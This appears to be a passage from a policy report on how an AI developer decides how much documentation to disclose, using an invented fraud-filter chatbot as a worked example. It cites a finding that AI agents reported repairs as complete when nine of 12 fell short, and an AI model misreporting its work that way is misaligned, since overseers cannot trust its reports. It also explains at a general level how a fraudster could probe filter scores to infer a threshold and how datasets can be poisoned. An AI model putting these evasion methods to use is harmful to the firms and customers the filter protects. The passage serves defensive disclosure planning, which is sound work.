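Publishing code has helped outsiders find flaws on a large scale. Google's OSS-Fuzz service automatically tests open-source software, reports flaws to the developers and checks whether they have fixed them. According to Wang and colleagues, it has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016. The researchers' agents found another 34 in open-source software, and developers had fixed ten of these when the researchers wrote their paper.

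But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Nine of the new flaws had existed for an average of at least 969 days. Commenting on the CERIAS article, Simson Garfinkel said that published code is more secure only if people check it and get the flaws fixed.

The order of disclosure and repair matters because attackers can often act faster than users. Wang and colleagues cite research in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Automated testing tools took a median of 324 days to find flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects. These are different tasks, but the figures suggest that a report can save an attacker a lot of searching.

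Users may take much longer than five hours to install a patch. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, 3% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Wijayadi and colleagues cite this figure and add that even critical systems can go unpatched for months or years.

More detail can help defenders as well as attackers. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to attack or repair software in five test environments. Some of the environments contained flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet fixed. Telling the agents roughly where to look in the code raised their average repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three environments and didn't change them in the other two.

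A smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol compared matched runs with and without these hints. The hints improved one of nine repairs and left eight unchanged. They improved one of seven attacks, worsened two and left four unchanged. The samples are too small to show whether the hints favour attackers or defenders.

The researchers also found that in 92 of 524 tests of defenders' work, the original attack no longer worked but at least one other attack did. Some of those tests covered unfinished repairs. In a separate exercise, the attacking agent could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates how often it got past the repair, because it also won if the repair broke the program.

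AI agents made all these repairs, and experienced programmers might do better. Still, a developer that wants to describe a weakness after fixing it should first test the repair against new attacks, because repeating the original test isn't enough. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In nine of 12 cases where an agent said it had completed a repair of the nonpublic software, the repair received less than full marks.

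### Training-data addresses

Publishing data sources creates a different risk, because an attacker may be able to change the data before a developer collects it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses instead of copies of the images. Someone who gained control of a listed address could change what later users downloaded. The researchers showed that such data poisoning was practical and cheap, and they identified a related risk for datasets that copy publicly editable websites at predictable times.

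One defence they recommended was to publish more information, by adding a digital fingerprint of each image to the list so that users can reject any image that no longer matches. For datasets copied at predictable times, they suggested making the timing harder to predict, which relies partly on secrecy.

The hypothetical company already has a copy of the forum posts, so someone who learns the forum's address now can't change that copy. But if the date of the next collection were public, they could try to influence what the company collects.

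### How much applies to model documents

The software experiments are most relevant to documents that describe a specific, unrepaired weakness. A vulnerability description often names the faulty part of a program, while a statement such as "The model refused 81% of requests" gives an attacker much less guidance. None of the experiments tested whether an attacker would benefit from a figure like that.

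Flaws are also easier to find in models than in ordinary software, and repairs are less certain to remove them. A fraudster can test a chatbot in plain language, without the skill needed to analyse a compiled program. Retraining a model may only reduce how often it fails, whereas a software repair may remove a flaw completely. If a developer releases an improved open model, attackers might compare it with the old one, as the agents compared two versions of a program. Leaving a weakness out of the release notes might then do little to protect people who still use the old model, though the software experiments didn't test this.

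The strength of the evidence varies with the kind of detail.

| Kind of detail | Most relevant evidence | Likely effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| General risks, such as weaker refusals in long conversations | Attackers can probe repeatedly, and the GPT-4 agent listed common types of attack without a description | Little delay, and users lose a warning |
| Aggregate results, such as an 81% refusal rate | No direct test in these experiments | Uncertain, but probably a short delay if attackers can test the model themselves |
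| Data sources | Research on poisoning lists of web addresses | Little protection for data already collected, but possibly more for future collections |
| Safeguard settings, such as a filter's threshold | Kerckhoffs's principle and the tests of protected programs | Some delay if the setting is hard to guess, and more if the developer can change it often |
| Unrepaired flaws, described precisely | Experiments with and without vulnerability descriptions | Often a substantial delay, but less when attackers have other sources or better agents |

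The case for withholding is therefore strongest for precise descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and even then the benefit is temporary. Security researchers commonly tell the developer first and publish later. Wang and colleagues, for example, planned to wait for a repair or for 90 days before releasing details of the flaws they had found. An AI developer could adopt a similar deadline, but a weakness that requires a new model may take longer to repair. In that case, the developer could still publish a general warning by the deadline and withhold the precise description until the new model has passed fresh tests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues' distinction between hazards and exploit details would allow this.

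## Applying the four methods to one model

Suppose the invented company launches a second product, a language model that answers customers' questions for shops, banks and insurers. These firms can use it only through the company's interface. An input filter gives each incoming message a fraud score from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.64.

The company made the model by fine-tuning another developer's open model. The training data were support conversations licensed from three retailers, pages from 2,600 websites, and practice conversations that a third developer's model generated. The company sells the product in the European Union, and its changes to the original model are extensive enough to make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model under the AI Act. Before launch, testers tried 300 times to get the model to help with fraud and succeeded 36 times (12%).

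### Eight items and their levels

The company applies the four methods to each item and rates the uplift from publishing that item in full.

It rates the uplift as low if publication would add less than 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, medium if it would add 2 to 10, and high if it would add more than 10. These limits might suit financial fraud, but they would be far too high for an attack that could kill people.

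| Item | Reader | Decision | Least detailed sufficient version | Uplift | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A shop | Does the model suit our service? | The tasks the company designed and tested it for | Low | Public |
| Upstream models | A bank | Should we test for a fault found in an older model? | Each model's name and version, and how the company used it | Low | Public |
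| Training-data summary | A retailer | Does the data resemble our customers' questions? | Types of data, languages, main sources and collection period | Low | Public |
| Full list of data sources | A rights holder | Should I object or ask for payment? | Whether the company used the holder's own site | Medium | Internal, with answers about single sites on request |
| Error rates by language | An insurer in France | How many staff do we need for wrongly blocked customers? | Rates for each language, to the nearest percentage point | Low | Public |
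| Overall red-team success rate | A bank | Should we add our own fraud check? | 12% of 300 attempts, with a short description of the test | Low | Public |
| Prompts that succeeded | An outside evaluator | Does the repair work? | The 36 prompts | High | Evaluators; customers get only the category, which becomes public after a repair |
| Filter's exact threshold | An insurer | How should we tune the filter? | Named settings with error rates, or the number if no setting fits | Medium | Customers approved to tune the filter |

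The ratings come from the uplift formula. Staff think a lone fraudster has a 10% chance of getting a usable scam message within a week without the 36 prompts, a 60% chance with them, and a 20% chance of finding them some other way. Publishing the prompts would therefore add 0.8 × 50 = 40 percentage points. Publishing the overall success rate would add perhaps one point, because the fraudster couldn't tell from it which approaches worked.

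One of the two error rates is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly blocks, which is 1% in English and 5% in French. An insurer that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would have about 500 of them blocked if they were in French and 100 if they were in English. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a customer of Microsoft's filtering service describes a similar problem. The filter blocked a question about whether someone preferred formal or informal address, and the customer suspected that it was stricter in French than in English. Published error rates for each language could show whether that is true, which one customer's impression can't.

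The invented filter also misses 4% to 6% of plainly worded fraud requests in every language, so a fraudster would gain little by switching languages. If one language had a clearly higher miss rate, as Polish did in the company's earlier test, the company could have warned the affected customers privately and published that rate after fixing the filter.

### The filter's threshold

Several customers have asked the company for the threshold. When staff ask why, most say the filter blocks too many harmless messages. These customers need to know what would happen if they changed the threshold, not its current value of 0.64.

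The company therefore offers strict, standard and relaxed settings and publishes error rates for each. Moving from standard to relaxed reduces wrongly blocked French messages from 5% to 1%, but raises missed fraud requests from 5% to 11%. Microsoft similarly lets customers choose whether to filter content of low, medium and high severity or only the more severe levels. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn detection off.

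One insurer finds that none of the three settings works, because its customers report stolen cards every day and the filter often mistakes these reports for fraud. The insurer needs to see the scores for its messages and choose its own threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that gives developers both a flag and a score for each category of harmful content, so they can set their own policies. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a contributor asked the company to publish the scores at which it flags content, because developers had to guess them.

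The scores may help a fraudster more than the threshold would. A fraudster who can see a message's score can reword the message until the score falls, and can also work out the threshold by noting which messages get through. Knowing that the threshold is 0.64 is of little use without the scores. If the fraudster could produce any score at will, seven messages would be enough to find the threshold among about 100 possible values, since each message would halve the possibilities. In practice the fraudster would need more messages.

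The company therefore gives scores only to customers it has approved to tune the filter, and lets each choose its own threshold. It also tells these customers the default threshold, since they could work it out. A fraudster who learns one insurer's threshold can't assume that other firms use it, and the insurer can change its threshold. The company should still watch for accounts that send many slightly different versions of one message, because a fraudster might get approval by posing as a customer.

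### The list of data sources

European law partly determines what rights holders can learn. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If the invented company qualifies, it has to list 130 of its 2,600 sites.

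It must also name its crawler and give the collection period, but it doesn't have to give the exact mix of data. The rules require less detail about licensed data because the rights holders are already parties to the licences. The company modified an existing model, so its summary needs to cover only the data it added, but it must name the original model. It must also name the model that generated the practice conversations, if that is a general-purpose model on the market. The names of these upstream models would therefore be public even if no customer had a use for them. The maximum fine for failing to comply is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

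Owners of the other 2,470 sites can't find out from the summary whether the invented company used their work. The European Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rights holders who ask about a particular domain. The company can answer yes or no without releasing the full list. It should ask for evidence that the requester holds rights in the site's content, so that a competitor can't rebuild the list by asking about one domain after another. A saboteur could ask about a site they own, but would learn little, because they can usually check the site's access logs to see which crawlers have visited.

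Authors may want more than this. Shoosmiths' *EU Releases Template for AI Training Data Transparency* quotes Burak Özgen of GESAC, which lobbies for authors and composers, who said the template "falls short of safeguarding the creative sector". He argued that the summary lacks the detail authors need to enforce their rights. The objection is reasonable for someone who writes on a large forum, because the summary shows that the company used the site but not whether it used their posts. The company could search its copy of the forum for a particular author's work, which the Commission doesn't require but which wouldn't expose other authors' work.

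The company keeps the full list internal because a saboteur could use it to find a poorly protected site and plant false material there before the next collection. It would still have to show the list to an authority that can legally demand it.

### When the methods disagree

Customers asked for the threshold, but the analysis of their decisions suggested that named settings would be enough. The company tests this by giving the settings to five of the customers who asked. Four can tune the filter with them, but the fifth, an insurer, can't, so the company releases the threshold to the insurer and similar customers.

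For upstream models, the disagreement is reversed. Nobody had asked for the models' names, but a bank would need them if researchers found a fault in one of the models. Publishing the names takes two lines and gives attackers little help, so the company would publish them even if the law didn't require it.

Evaluators need the successful prompts in full, but publishing them would give attackers high uplift. The company therefore leaves the prompts unredacted and restricts who receives them.

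The two managers still disagree about the 12% success rate. The head of security thinks publishing it will attract fraudsters, while the head of customer support thinks banks will add a check only if they see a figure. Neither has much evidence. Before the test, the company agreed to publish overall results unless someone could name a step of an attack that the results would make easier. Nobody can name one, so the company publishes the rate.

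The company applies these rules in order:

1. Meet legal duties to disclose information or keep it confidential.
2. If a less detailed version supports the reader's decision and helps attackers less, release that version.
3. If the reader needs the full version and publishing it would noticeably help attackers, give it to fewer people or release it later.
4. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, publish items with low uplift and restrict the others until a fixed review date.

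When two ways of sharing a document protect it equally well, the company should choose the one that is easier for readers. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend minimising the steps and approvals readers need, as far as an organisation's objectives allow. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) encourages providers to consider publishing some or all of the information they prepare for authorities and downstream firms.

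The fourth rule is a presumption, and another company could reasonably choose a stricter one, as long as it does so before seeing the test results.

### If people can download the model

Suppose the invented company releases both the model's weights and the filter. Releasing the weights would change some of these levels, because the company would lose much of its control over the model. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) explains that users can modify an open model to remove its safeguards and that the developer can't shut down systems other people have built with it.

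| Item | Sold through an interface | Released for download | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by language | Public | Public, with a warning that they may not apply to modified copies | People can retrain the model or change the filter |
| Overall red-team success rate | Public, with the filter on | Public, with and without the filter | People can run the model without the filter |
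| Category of prompts that succeeded | Customers until a repair, then public | Public on the day of release | The company can't contact every user or repair every copy |
| The 36 prompts | Evaluators, with possible publication after a repair | Evaluators, with no planned publication | Old copies would remain vulnerable |
| Filter's default threshold | Approved customers | Public | Anyone can read it in the filter's settings |

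The other levels stay the same, but the public entry on intended use should be longer because the company can no longer add safeguards for everyone and has to tell users which ones to add themselves. Partnership on AI suggests that model hosts could check that documentation is complete and clear before they accept a model, so a vague card might delay the release. The EU requires the training-data summary even if the model is free and open-source. The full list of sources stays internal because it would help a saboteur prepare for the next data collection, however the company releases the current model.

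Withholding the prompts may also protect fewer people if someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing and shares the modified copy. If that copy raised a lone fraudster's chance of success without the prompts from 10% to 50%, publishing the prompts would add 8 percentage points instead of 40. The uplift would fall from high to medium, mainly because fraud had become easier for everyone.

The company should therefore make these decisions before it releases the weights. Partnership on AI describes a staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through an interface and watches for new risks. During that stage, the company can still fix a weakness for every user at once. If users of the downloadable model would need a warning too dangerous to publish, the company should reconsider releasing the weights.

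### Who prepares, challenges and signs

Amironesei and Dunietz advise against giving the whole documentation job to one person. They recommend appointing "documentarians" to coordinate the work, ask questions and raise concerns, while experts write about the parts they worked on. For example, the invented company's data engineer would describe the sources, and its testers would describe the red-team test. Amironesei and Dunietz don't assign anyone to approve disclosure levels.

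The company can divide the decision like this:

- The documentarian collects the experts' accounts and proposes a level for each item.
- The head of customer support challenges each restriction by naming a reader who would decide worse without the detail.
- The head of security challenges each release by naming an attacker and the step it would make easier.
- An executive who isn't responsible for the model's sales settles any disagreement and signs the decision.

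Documentation should start well before launch. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend documenting planned data sources during design and revising the record as the project changes. They also suggest preparing partial internal documents at milestones, which for this company might be before the crawler runs, after training and after the red-team test. If the company waited until launch, the data engineer might have left and nobody might remember why the crawler skipped certain sites.

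For each item, the company records which versions it released and to whom, its reasons and uplift estimates, any objections, who signed the decision, and when to review it. The NIST draft's default profile requires an identifier for each version of the document and recommends describing how the organisation checked the document's accuracy. Signatories to the EU Code must protect their records from unintended changes.

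This record could help an attacker as much as the documents it describes. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation work can copy sensitive data into places with weak access controls. The company should keep the 36 prompts in a restricted file and put only the file's reference number in the record.

### Appeals and new decisions

When the company refuses a request, it should give its reasons and explain how to appeal. Someone who neither prepared nor signed the original decision should hear the appeal. Fourteen days would be a reasonable limit, since that is normally the longest the EU Code allows for requests from downstream providers. NIST recommends a formal and timely process for the public, employees and contractors to raise concerns about misuse, and the company could handle appeals through the same process.

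Suppose a journalist asks for the 36 prompts and the company refuses. In her appeal, she explains that she wants to know whether the testers tried realistic frauds. The reviewer offers her a list of the types of fraud the testers tried and asks an outside evaluator to say publicly whether the prompts were realistic. She can then judge the test without receiving the prompts. If a rights holder and the company still disagree after an appeal, they could try mediation, which the Commission encourages for disputes over training-data summaries.

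The company also reopens a decision when something changes:

- **A repair:** It tests the repair against new attacks and, if it holds, publishes the category of prompts that used to succeed.
- **A leak:** It warns affected customers, changes the threshold if that is what leaked, and decides whether withholding the detail still protects anyone.
- **A new version:** It repeats the tests and replaces the old rates. OpenAI warns that upgrades to its moderation model may require customers to recalibrate policies based on its scores, and the invented company should warn its own customers before an upgrade.
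- **A new legal duty:** It checks every affected item, including those it already publishes. Further training can also trigger an existing duty. The European Commission says providers that train a model on additional data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Some changes will go unnoticed, so every restricted item also needs a review date, at most a year away.

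### A shorter version for a small developer

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend matching the process to an organisation's size and resources. The table gives rough estimates of the staff time needed for the eight items, excluding tests of the model itself.

| Task | Full procedure | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Interview readers and review their requests | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Identify decisions and write the reduced versions | 18 hours | 3 hours |
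| Search for withheld details and estimate uplift | 32 hours | 2 hours |
| Challenge, sign and publish | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 78 hours | 10 hours |

The full procedure would take one person about two weeks. Searching takes longest, because several people have to look for the withheld details separately.

A firm with five employees could do the following:

1. Publish the intended use, upstream models, training-data summary, error rates and overall test results, unless someone can name an attack they would help.
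2. Ask two customers what they have been unable to find.
3. For each remaining item, write down who needs it, what they would decide, and which step of an attack it would make easier.
4. Ask a colleague to spend two hours trying to find or work out the withheld details.
5. Have a second person sign the decisions, set a review date six months away, and publish an address for requests and appeals.

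If one person finds a detail in a two-hour search, it is probably easy for attackers to find too, so the firm gains little by withholding it. Failing to find it is only weak evidence that attackers won't. The firm also won't have good uplift estimates, so it should restrict anything that describes a working attack.

Finding someone independent to hear appeals may be harder than finding ten hours. If everyone at the firm helped make the decisions, the firm could ask an outside adviser to hear appeals, or agree with another small developer to hear each other's under a confidentiality agreement. The other developer shouldn't be a direct competitor, because it would see what the firm had withheld.
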